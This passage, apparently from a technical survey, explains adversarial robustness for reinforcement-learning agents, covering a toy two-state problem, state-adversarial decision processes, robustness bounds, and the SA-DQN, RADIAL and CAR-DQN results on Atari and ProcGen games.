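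In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues trained four models on simulated camera interference, such as laser glare and blur caused by ultrasound. They report an average loss of about 3% when there is no interference, but the success rates they list fell by only 1.4 points on average. The changes ranged from a loss of 7.8 points, for π0 on long tasks, to a gain of 1.4 points. The training used random interference rather than searching for the worst case, so it was milder than strict adversarial training.

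Adversarial training can still greatly reduce ordinary performance if it removes information that the task needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked a real robot arm with specially chosen lighting. Simple adversarial training taught the model to treat colour as noise. The model still did well on greyscale images, but on tasks that depend on colour its success rate without an attack fell from 78.8% to at most 48.8%. A version of the training that preserved colour information reached 95.0% without an attack and 88.8% under attack, so most of the loss came from the choice of training images.

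Reinforcement learning adds another way for training to fail. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) covers robot models trained by reinforcement learning on randomly altered images, with no attacker involved. When the actor, the network that chooses actions, received the altered images, its actions varied widely and it never improved on its performance before reinforcement learning. Training was stable and ordinary performance didn't suffer when only the critic, the network that estimates future reward, received them.

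## A small decision problem: why robustness can cost an agent more than a classifier

Making an agent robust reduces its ordinary performance partly because of the task itself, and no training method can remove that part of the loss. A made-up problem with two states shows why.

### Two states that look alike

At every step the state is A or B with equal probability, whatever the agent did before. The correct action is action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. The reward is +1 for the correct action and −1 for the wrong one. The observations of A and B differ by less than the attack budget, so an attacker can show the agent either observation in either state.

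Suppose a policy follows its observation with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the opposite action. Without an attack, it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ per step on average. If the attacker swaps the observations, it earns $1 - 2p$.

| Probability of trusting the observation | Reward per step, no attack | Reward per step, observations swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
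| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent takes action 1 with probability $q_A$ after seeing A and $q_B$ after seeing B, it earns $q_A - q_B$ without an attack and $-|q_A - q_B|$ under the worst one. Any gain without an attack therefore becomes an equal loss under the worst attack, and no policy that uses only the current observation can earn more than zero under that attack. The agent can protect itself fully by tossing a coin, but it then gives up its whole clean return.

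If action 1 is correct in both A and B, the agent can always take it and earn +1 per step with or without an attack, so protection doesn't reduce the clean return. In an intermediate case, the observation includes a strong feature that the attacker can't change and that identifies the state 95% of the time, as in the two-feature problem of Tsipras and colleagues. An agent that relies on this feature alone earns $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ per step, so protection reduces the clean return by a tenth.

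These percentages depend on where zero sits on the reward scale. If a wrong action earned 0 instead of −1, an agent that tossed a coin would earn 0.5 per step on average and lose half the clean return instead of all of it.

A single step of this problem is classification. A classifier that had to tell A from B under attack would fall from 100% to 50% accuracy, so the example doesn't yet show that agents lose more. Agents may face this conflict more often, though. CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are at least six times the usual budget apart, but control tasks don't guarantee such a gap. A car just short of a junction and a car just past it can have almost the same position reading and need different steering. Unlike a classifier's predictions, an agent's actions also affect its later rewards and, during training, the data it learns from.

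### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Zhang and colleagues, who defined observation attacks in 2020, added the set $B_\epsilon(s)$ of observations that an attacker may show in state $s$, and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The value of a policy $\pi$ under the worst attack then satisfies

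$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\big].$$

Only the choice of action depends on the false observation $\hat s$. For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack is an ordinary decision problem in which the attacker chooses the observations and receives the negative of the agent's reward. In a small problem, we can solve it exactly by applying the equation repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the policy that always trusts its observation has a value of 100 without an attack and −100 with one.

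Finding the best policy is harder. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, by a rule that doesn't change over time. Every ordinary Markov decision process has a stationary policy that is at least as good as any other from every state, and this policy doesn't need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist under attack.

The two-state problem is an example. A policy that always takes action 1 has a value of 1 from state A, because it earns +1 on the first step and zero on average after that. Its value from state B is −1. For a policy that always takes action 2, the two values are reversed. A best policy would therefore need a value of at least 1 from both states. But a policy can get 1 from A only by taking action 1 after every observation, which gives it −1 from B.

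Zhang and colleagues used an example with three states and rewards of 0 and 1. The policy that is best without an attack has a value of 100 from every state, but this falls to 0 under attack. Choosing actions by coin toss gives 50 from every state, with or without an attack. Always taking action 1 gives 100 from two of the states under attack, but 0 from the third. Under attack, none of the eight deterministic stationary policies does at least as well as the coin toss from every state.

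An engineer can still look for the policy with the highest average value over the usual starting states, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In the two-state problem with a random start, choosing actions by coin toss and always taking the same action both have an average value of zero.

### Why memory can help

Suppose the attacker swaps the observations at every step and the agent can see its rewards. An agent with memory can trust the first observation, notice the reward of −1, and from then on take the opposite action to the one each observation calls for, earning +1 per step after a single mistake.

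Once the attacker's rule is fixed, the problem is partially observable, because the agent sees only a distorted version of the true state. The best policy for such a problem generally depends on past observations and actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed this in a small grid with a target and several traps. They computed the best policy for the grid without an attacker exactly, without using a neural network. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell made an agent following that policy run into a trap repeatedly. A history-dependent policy computed for the same attacker was robust.

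The grid also shows that better networks can't solve the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a network that extracts features incorrectly and a policy that would fail even if the network extracted every feature perfectly.

Memory does not always help, though. If the attacker in the two-state problem shows A at every step, the observations carry no information. Because the states are random, the agent can't infer the current state from past ones either, so every agent earns zero on average. If the states alternated between A and B instead, an agent that remembered its last action and reward would know the current state without needing the observation.

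### A bound on the loss, and why it is so loose

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss by how much an attack can change the agent's action probabilities, measured by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The bound is

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le C\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

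where $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack. This is the constant as corrected by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The original proof left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 in size, the constant is 20,000, and the original formula gave 19,802. Andam and colleagues also proved a version that averages the distance over the states the policy visits instead of taking the maximum.

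A constant of 20,000 makes the bound almost useless as a guarantee. With these rewards, every value lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower a state's value by more than 200. The bound is below 200 only if the action probabilities differ by less than 0.01 between every state and every observation the attacker could show there. For a deterministic policy, this difference is either 0 or 1, so the bound is either 0 or 20,000.

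In the two-state problem, the distance between the action probabilities after seeing A and after seeing B is $|2p-1|$. With $p = 0.6$, the value is 20 without an attack and −20 with one, so the true loss is 40, but the bound is 4,000. The bound is 100 times the true loss for every $p$ except one half, because it must also hold for tasks in which a wrong action also leads to worse states.

In such tasks the bound can be close to the true loss. Suppose an agent earns +1 per step until its first wrong action, then −1 at that step and every step after. It never errs without an attack, so its clean value is 100. If an attack makes it err with probability 0.001 per step, its value falls to about 82, a loss of about 18 compared with the bound of 20. The large constant in the bound therefore reflects a real effect, because an attack that rarely changes the agent's action can still greatly reduce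 its value when mistakes are permanent.

### The robustness regulariser and what it forbids

Since the loss is at most a constant times the change in action probabilities, one can protect an agent by penalising that change. Zhang and colleagues replaced the maximum over all states, which nobody can compute for a large task, with a sum over the states in the agent's experience. They also replaced the constant with an adjustable weight $\kappa$:

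$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s), \pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $D$ is a measure of difference suited to the type of agent. Total variation is hard to compute for many policies, so they often used the KL divergence instead, since $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For an agent that outputs continuous forces with random noise, this penalises the squared distance between its average actions at $s$ and $\hat s$, relative to the noise.

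A deep Q-network doesn't randomise, so its total variation distance jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues used the gap between the estimated values instead:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q_\theta(\hat s, a) - Q_\theta(\hat s, a^*(s))\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

Without an attack, the agent prefers the action $a^*(s)$. The penalty stops falling once this action scores at least $c$ higher than every other action at every permitted observation.

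The bound justifies the form of the penalty but gives little guidance on its weight. Andam and colleagues note that researchers usually leave constants like $C$ out of the training objective because such constants would give robustness far too much weight. Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\kappa$ between 0.003 and 1 for one type of agent, keeping its other settings fixed.

A smooth policy can't change its action sharply between nearby observations. In the two-state problem with the total variation penalty, a policy with $p \ge 0.5$ scores $(1-\kappa)(2p-1)$ per step. Training pushes $p$ up to 1 if $\kappa$ is below 1, which gives no protection, and down to one half if $\kappa$ is above 1, which reduces the clean return to zero. If A and B need the same action, the penalty doesn't conflict with the reward.

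The regulariser also penalises a change of action by the same amount whether the two actions are equally good or one of them leads off a cliff. And because it compares the policy only with itself, an agent that makes the same bad choice everywhere incurs no penalty. The reward has to provide the incentive to choose good actions, much as the accuracy term in TRADES provides the incentive to classify correctly.

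### What a classifier does not have to deal with

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 87%, as on CIFAR-10 in 2017, can be much worse for an agent that has to act correctly many times in a row than for a classifier. If errors are independent across steps, the chance of 20 steps without an error falls from $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ to $0.87^{20} \approx 6\%$.

How much this matters depends on the task. In the two-state problem a mistake affects only one step, so the reward falls from 0.90 to 0.74 per step. If the first mistake ended the game, the agent would average 19 correct actions at the higher accuracy and 6.7 at the lower one. Mistakes can also lead to unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more likely. Reinforcement learning gives some protection because the agent practises recovering from its own mistakes, unlike a controller that only imitates an expert.

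Training is also more fragile, because the agent learns from its own experience. Suppose an attacker swaps the observations in a fraction $f$ of the training steps of the two-state problem. After the agent sees A, action 1 earns $1 - 2f$ on average. If $f$ is one quarter, action 1 still looks better than action 2. If $f$ is one half, both actions earn zero on average and the agent learns nothing. If the attacker swaps every observation, the agent learns to choose the wrong action for the state it sees, which earns +1 per step against this attacker and −1 per step without one.

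Acting badly can also keep an agent from learning to act well. Suppose a task gives a reward only after ten correct actions in a row. An agent that acts correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of its attempts, but one that chooses at random between two actions succeeds in only one attempt in 1,024. If training against attacks makes the agent's actions more random before it has found the reward, it may never find it.

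Many agents also learn from their own estimates. A deep Q-network adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

that contains its own estimate for the next state. An error of $e$ in every target adds up to an error of $e/(1-\gamma)$ in the values, or $100e$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. An error in a photograph's label doesn't grow like this.

Lechner's robot experiments come closest to isolating the effect of acting on mistakes. The robots' networks learned without reward, so poor exploration and unstable value estimates can't explain the failed driving scenarios. But the experiments didn't separate the effect of errors that accumulate from the effect of errors at a few critical moments.

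The evidence on training is less clear. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated one-legged robot during half of its training steps, its clean return fell from 3,168 to 174. The attacks affected its experience, its value estimates and its exploration all at once, so the experiment can't show which effect caused the drop. With the regulariser, which leaves the robot's experience unattacked, the clean return was 3,704. This suggests that the attacked experience, rather than robustness itself, caused the collapse, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

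In the data-augmentation experiments on robot arms, which involved no attacker, altering only the critic's images did no harm, so value estimates were not the weak point.

### When the best clean policy is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the conflict in the two-state problem is rare. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. Their consistency assumption is that

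$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \hat s \in B_\epsilon(s).$$

In other words, no permitted change makes a state look like one that needs a different action.

If this is true, the best clean policy is also the best policy under attack. It takes the best action for the state it sees, which is also the best action for the true state. An attacker therefore can't reduce its return, and no other policy can do better even without an attack. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so what matters is how often the assumption holds.

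Li and colleagues also explain why ordinary deep Q-networks are so easy to attack even though they aim for this same policy. Training makes their average error small, but an attacker looks for states where the error is large. Suppose the states are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and the network chooses the wrong action only in strips 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.01 apart. It is right in 99% of states, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can reach a strip from every state. A small enough maximum error prevents this, because the network always chooses correctly if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true value and the best action's true value exceeds the others' by more than $2\delta$.

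Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on large errors near each observation. For each remembered step $i$, it finds the permitted observation at which the network's estimate is furthest from the target:

$$g_i = \max_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s_i', a') - Q_\theta(\hat s, a_i) \Big|.$$

The target comes from the unaltered next state and an older copy $\bar\theta$ of the weights. The training loss is a weighted sum of these errors, with the largest ones weighted most:

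$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\lambda}}.$$

Only the largest error in the batch counts when $\lambda$ is close to 0, and all the errors count equally when it is very large. Unlike the regulariser, this loss pulls the estimates at altered observations towards the value the agent should learn, not just towards the agent's current choice.

Li and colleagues tested CAR-DQN on four Atari games, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel and ten steps of PGD. The table shows the version that uses interval bound propagation to bound the worst error:

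| Game | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,350 | 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 |

CAR-DQN's clean score was about 2% lower than the standard agent's in Freeway and no lower in the other three games. The 19% gain in RoadRunner may be partly due to extra training, because CAR-DQN started from a standard agent that had trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million.

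Most of the protection seems to come from the search for the worst observation, and less from the emphasis on the largest errors in a batch. In separate RoadRunner tests, an agent trained on ordinary average errors scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 with one. CAR-DQN with equal weights on all errors scored 40,890 without an attack and 36,760 with one. Moderate emphasis on the largest errors raised these scores to 49,500 and 48,230, but using only the largest error in each batch lowered the score without an attack to 25,160.

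The protection doesn't always extend to larger budgets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked the same agents with budgets of 3/255 and 5/255 in a follow-up paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. CAR-DQN still scored 21 in Pong, but its RoadRunner score fell to 28,588 at 3/255 and 15,592 at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN, another robust agent, scored 42,162 and 23,248. Its high score at 3/255 suggests that robustness was possible in the game at that budget, and that CAR-DQN's training caused most of its drop.

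### Where the assumption fails

The consistency assumption is false in the two-state problem and appears to be false in the grid with traps, because an exact best policy failed there under attack. The 2025 follow-up drops the assumption and instead restricts the attacker to showing observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state, which excludes the same difficult cases.

Li and colleagues prove that such cases can arise only within $\epsilon$ of a state where two or more actions tie for best, or where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes. They argue that these cases are very rare in complex tasks, filling a volume of about $\epsilon^d$ when a state consists of $d$ numbers.

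That estimate is too optimistic for many tasks. If $Q^*$ has no jumps and the best action changes from one region to another, the two regions' best actions must have equal value along the whole border between them. Suppose the states fill a unit square with a straight border across it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the states within $\epsilon$ of the border fill 2% of the square, whereas $\epsilon^2$ is only 0.01%. Volume is also a poor measure of the risk, because an agent may spend much of its time near a border.

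Ties usually cause little loss, however, because the second-best action near a tie is almost as good as the best, so an attacker who changes the agent's choice gains little at each step. The large losses occur at jumps, where a tiny difference in the state makes a large difference to what the agent should do. A and B are one example, and two positions of a car on either side of the last point where it can still brake in time are another.

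Atari games at a budget of 1/255 are an easy test of the assumption that nearby states rarely need different actions. Moving a ball by one pixel usually changes the brightness of several pixels by far more than that, so the attacker can seldom make one position in the game look like another. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues likewise attributes the weakness of Atari agents mainly to their networks. CAR-DQN's scores are therefore good evidence that better training can remove network errors with little loss of ordinary performance, but they only weakly support the assumption. It is more likely to fail for a robot whose observation is a short list of positions and speeds, because a slightly altered list often describes another state the robot could be in.

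## Atari agents: from training on attacked frames to penalising unstable choices

Researchers first tried to make Atari agents robust by attacking their screen images during training, the method that works for image classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this in 2020, the agents lost up to half their ordinary score and gained almost no protection. Agents trained with a penalty on unstable choices do much better. At a budget of 1/255, the best of them withstand PGD and play about as well as standard agents, although they may perform worse under natural changes such as extra brightness.

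### Training on attacked frames

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, first trained deep Q-networks to play Pong and Breakout on unattacked frames until their scores were close to their best. They then continued training while attacking each frame with the same probability $p$, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004 (about 1/255). They did not change the rewards.

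With $p$ at 0.2 or 0.4, an agent's score dropped and then recovered, but with $p$ at 0.8 or 1, it dropped and stayed low for the rest of the experiment. When Behzadan and Munir then switched the attack off, the agents that had recovered played almost as well as the originals, and the others played much worse. Training under attack also made agents more resistant when FGSM altered every frame.

A deep Q-network learns from random samples of past frames stored in a memory. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once this memory holds enough attacked frames. That would explain the delay, but not why heavier attacks prevented recovery, since they fill the memory with attacked frames sooner. The reason may be the same as in the two-state problem, where an agent stops learning the correct action once the attacker swaps half of the observations. The threshold in Pong and Breakout also lay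 somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The comparison is loose because a slightly altered Pong frame still differs from a frame with the ball somewhere else.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained an A3C agent on Pong, then retrained it with either random noise or FGSM on every frame. An A3C agent's network gives each action a probability, and the agent learns from its latest play rather than from a memory of past play. Even with every frame altered, the agent learned to play well again. It then resisted FGSM, including perturbations larger than those used in retraining. The type of agent may explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues had found A3C agents harder to attack than deep Q-networks. Kos and Song tested the retrained agents only in noisy or attacked games, so their results don't show how retraining affected clean play.

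Kos and Song also had evidence that the protection was limited. Starting from a single frame, they moved step by step in the direction of the attack and in a random direction, and recorded which action the agent chose at each point. The action changed often between neighbouring points, and retraining seemed to make it change even more often. Such an agent may resist one quick attack while many slightly altered frames still change its choice. They warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed.

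The timing of an attack matters too. Kos and Song attacked an ordinary agent only when its value estimate was high, which usually meant it was about to score. Attacking about 120 frames per game this way did far more damage than attacking 125 evenly spaced ones. Training on randomly chosen frames, as Behzadan and Munir did, doesn't specifically prepare an agent for an attacker who targets these moments.

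In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained agents on cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart), mountain car and two simulated robots, rather than on Atari games, and tested them with altered physical properties such as mass and friction. Their attack, the part of the work that matters for Atari, steers the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value, while the attack of Huang and colleagues only pushes the agent away from its preferred action. The difference matters because changing the agent's choice does little harm if the second-best action is almost as good.

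#### The 2020 re-run

Zhang and colleagues trained deep Q-networks by Behzadan and Munir's method on four games, attacking half of the frames during training. In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, in BankHeist a car robs banks while avoiding the police, and in RoadRunner a bird flees from a coyote. They tested the agents by attacking every frame with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255.

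| Game | Standard training, no attack | Attacked frames, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Attacked frames, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,126 | 56 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 | 22,944 | 0 | 14 |

The clean score fell in all four games, by 14% in BankHeist, 25% in Freeway and 50% in RoadRunner. In Pong it fell by 10.9 points, about a quarter of the range from −21 to 21. Under attack, the agents scored no better than standard agents in Pong or Freeway, 14 points higher in RoadRunner and slightly lower in BankHeist.

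These results look much worse than those of 2017, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Behzadan and Munir tested their agents with the one-step attack they had used in training, and classifiers trained against FGSM can also fail against PGD. The re-run attacked half of the frames, which is between the 40% from which Behzadan and Munir's agents recovered and the 80% from which they did not. Attacking fewer frames might have reduced ordinary performance less, but nothing in the re-run suggests that it would have protected the agents against PGD.

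### Penalising unstable choices

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-DQN, adds the robustness regulariser to the ordinary training loss. This penalty grows with the margin by which another action's estimated value could exceed that of the agent's preferred action within the $\epsilon$-ball. The agent plays on unaltered frames during training, so poor play under attack can't spoil the experience it learns from.

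The trainer can look for the worst frame with PGD or compute a limit that no frame in the ball can exceed. For the limits, Zhang and colleagues used a convex relaxation, which encloses the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape. It serves the same purpose as interval bound propagation in Lechner's robots, but usually gives tighter limits and takes more computation. The two versions of SA-DQN did equally well in Pong, where both scored 21 with and without an attack. In the other games they differed:

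| Game | PGD version, no attack | PGD version, attacked | Bounded version, no attack | Bounded version, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

Bounding the outputs gave much better protection. Compared with standard agents, it lowered the clean score by 12% in Freeway, 6% in BankHeist and 2% in RoadRunner, though RoadRunner scores varied by far more than 2% between episodes. Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps did no further damage.

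The bounds can also prove that no attack within the budget would change a particular action. They proved this for every action in the Pong and Freeway test games and for 98.4% of actions in BankHeist, but for only 47.5% in RoadRunner. An action without a proof may still be safe, because the bounds are wider than the true range of outputs.

A 2019 method by Fischer and colleagues had also used output bounds to protect agents, by training a separate robust network to imitate a Q-network. It kept most of the score in Pong and Freeway, but reached only 239 points in BankHeist and 12,107 in RoadRunner with no attack, so bounding the outputs does not guarantee good clean performance.

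### RADIAL: weighting each mistake by its cost

SA-DQN treats all changes of action alike, including harmless ones. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, changed this with a method called RADIAL. For each action $y$ in state $s$, interval bound propagation gives a lower limit $\underline{Q}(s,y)$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}(s,y)$ on the network's value estimate over the whole $\epsilon$-ball. If the lower limit for the chosen action $a$ is above the upper limits for all the others, no attack within budget can change the choice. Otherwise the ranges overlap, and RADIAL penalises the overlap in proportion to how much worse the other action is:

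$$L = \kappa L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\kappa)\sum_{y \ne a} D(s,y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(s,y)\Big\},$$

where $D(s,y) = \max\{0,\ Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\}$ is the difference in value on the unaltered frame. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}D$ demands a safety margin between the ranges, so that they do more than just avoid touching. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.8 for deep Q-networks. A larger $\kappa$ here means less emphasis on robustness.

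Suppose the network assigns values of 10, 9.9 and 4 to actions A, B and C, and an attack can move each estimate up or down by 4. Without an attack, the agent chooses A.

| Other action | Range of the other action | Overlap with A's range (6 to 14) | Difference in value $D$ | RADIAL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.9 to 13.9 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (7.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.8 |
| C | 0 to 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 × (2 + 3) = 30 |

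B overlaps more with A, but confusing the two loses the agent almost no reward, so RADIAL concentrates on C. With the same ranges, SA-DQN's penalty would depend only on the largest overlap, which is B's. The penalty would also continue until A led B by a fixed margin, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1, even though the real difference is 0.1.

They started from the standard agents that Zhang and colleagues had published, which had trained for 6 million steps, and trained them for another 4.5 million steps with RADIAL. During the first 4 million of these, the budget rose gradually from 0 to 1/255. On their hardware, the whole process took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. They then tested all three types of agent with ten steps of PGD on every frame, at the training budget and at two larger ones:

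| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Standard | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
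| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL's clean score fell only in Freeway, by 2%. It rose by about 2% in BankHeist and 3% in RoadRunner, perhaps because of the extra training, though the RoadRunner difference is small enough to be chance. Both robust methods kept the maximum score of 21 in Pong, but a robust agent could have become a slightly weaker player and still have won every point.

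The standard agents are also fairly basic. Zhang and colleagues call their published implementation, *SA-DQN*, mostly a proof of concept, and it leaves out stronger training techniques such as Rainbow and C51. Robust agents could compare less favourably with the best standard agents, as robust classifiers do with the best standard classifiers on CIFAR-10.

In the 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, RADIAL's RoadRunner score at 5/255 was almost the same as in the original RADIAL paper and well above that of their own CAR-DQN. With no attack, CAR-DQN played about as well as a standard agent. Training at 1/255 therefore now reduces the clean score very little in these games, but agents still don't fully resist larger attacks.

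### When the penalty ruins the policy

The good clean scores depend on the exact form of the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a version of RADIAL that minimised an upper limit on the ordinary training loss under attack, which is closer to adversarial training for classifiers. With no attack, it scored 9.9 in Pong, 21.8 in Freeway, 1,319 in BankHeist and 40,815 in RoadRunner. An attack with a budget of 1/255 cut the RoadRunner score to 4,240. Agents trained with the overlap penalty scored higher in all four games, both with no attack and under an attack with the same budget, so most of these losses came from the training method and were not inevitable for a robust agent.

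The agent scored 21.8 on Freeway at every attack budget, and the bounds proved every action safe. An agent that made the same move regardless of what it saw would produce this result.

The size of the safety margin can cause the same kind of collapse. The margin in RADIAL is half of $D$, and Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a quarter and three quarters:

| Margin, as a share of $D$ | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, 5/255 | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, 5/255 |
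|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,348 | 1,114 | 20,385 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 44,495 | 23,820 |
| 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

At three quarters, the score no longer depended on the attack. Oikarinen and colleagues think that the requirement was too strict and the policy became a simple one with a lower reward. The first row is harder to explain, because the clean score in RoadRunner was less than half the score at the usual margin, although a smaller margin demands less robustness and should leave the clean score higher. Training in this game is probably unstable, and a single run may be a poor measure of how much a given penalty lowers the clean score.

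### Is the attack strong enough?

PGD is designed to change the agent's action, which does not always lower its score. RADIAL's Freeway score was slightly higher under attack than without one. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the agent's original choices are not always the best ones, so an attack that changes them can accidentally help.

They therefore added a harsher test. At every step, it uses the output bounds to list the actions an attacker might be able to cause, and makes the agent take the one with the lowest estimated value. At a budget of 1/255, RADIAL scored 45,770 in RoadRunner in this test. SA-DQN scored 0, although it had scored 44,300 under PGD. The zero may be too pessimistic, because loose bounds can list actions that no real attack could cause. SA-DQN's true worst score lies between 0 and 44,300.

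The same test casts doubt on the apparent robustness of A3C agents. Without any robust training, the A3C agent of Oikarinen and colleagues still scored 21 in Pong and 31,040 in RoadRunner under PGD at 1/255, but it got the lowest possible score in both games under that harsher test. They suggest that the network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, absorb small changes, and that the randomness of A3C's training prepares the agent for occasional wrong moves. Kos and Song's A3C agent was easy to attack with perturbations of similar size, so using A3C doesn't guarantee robustness.

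Training the A3C agent with RADIAL lowered its clean score by 7% in BankHeist and did not lower it in Pong or RoadRunner. Its RoadRunner score under a 5/255 attack rose from 350 to 31,545, higher than that of the robust deep Q-network. With no attack, both the robust and the standard A3C agents scored about 10,000 points less than the deep Q-network in that game, so the difference comes from the choice of algorithm rather than from robust training.

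### Levels the agent has never seen

An Atari agent plays the same game in training and in testing, so a good score may partly reflect memorisation. Oikarinen and colleagues also used ProcGen, a set of games whose levels a program generates. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. The standard agents used PPO, a widely used method that, like A3C, learns a probability for each action. Both kinds of agent trained for 25 million steps, so extra training can't explain a good result for the robust ones. The table shows scores with no attack:

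| Game | Standard, training levels | RADIAL, training levels | Standard, full range | RADIAL, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 28.03 | 26.09 | 26.08 |
| Coinrun | 8.31 | 7.12 | 6.65 | 6.66 |
| Jumper | 8.69 | 6.59 | 4.22 | 3.85 |

On the training levels, the robust agents scored 7% to 24% lower than the standard ones. On the full range of levels, the gap disappeared in Fruitbot and Coinrun and shrank to 9% in Jumper. Yang and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where the robust network fitted its training images almost perfectly and lost accuracy on new ones. The penalty may have stopped the agents from memorising details of particular levels. The benefit depended on training with enough levels. When Oikarinen and colleagues used only 10 levels of Fruitbot, the robust agent did worse than the standard one on new levels too.

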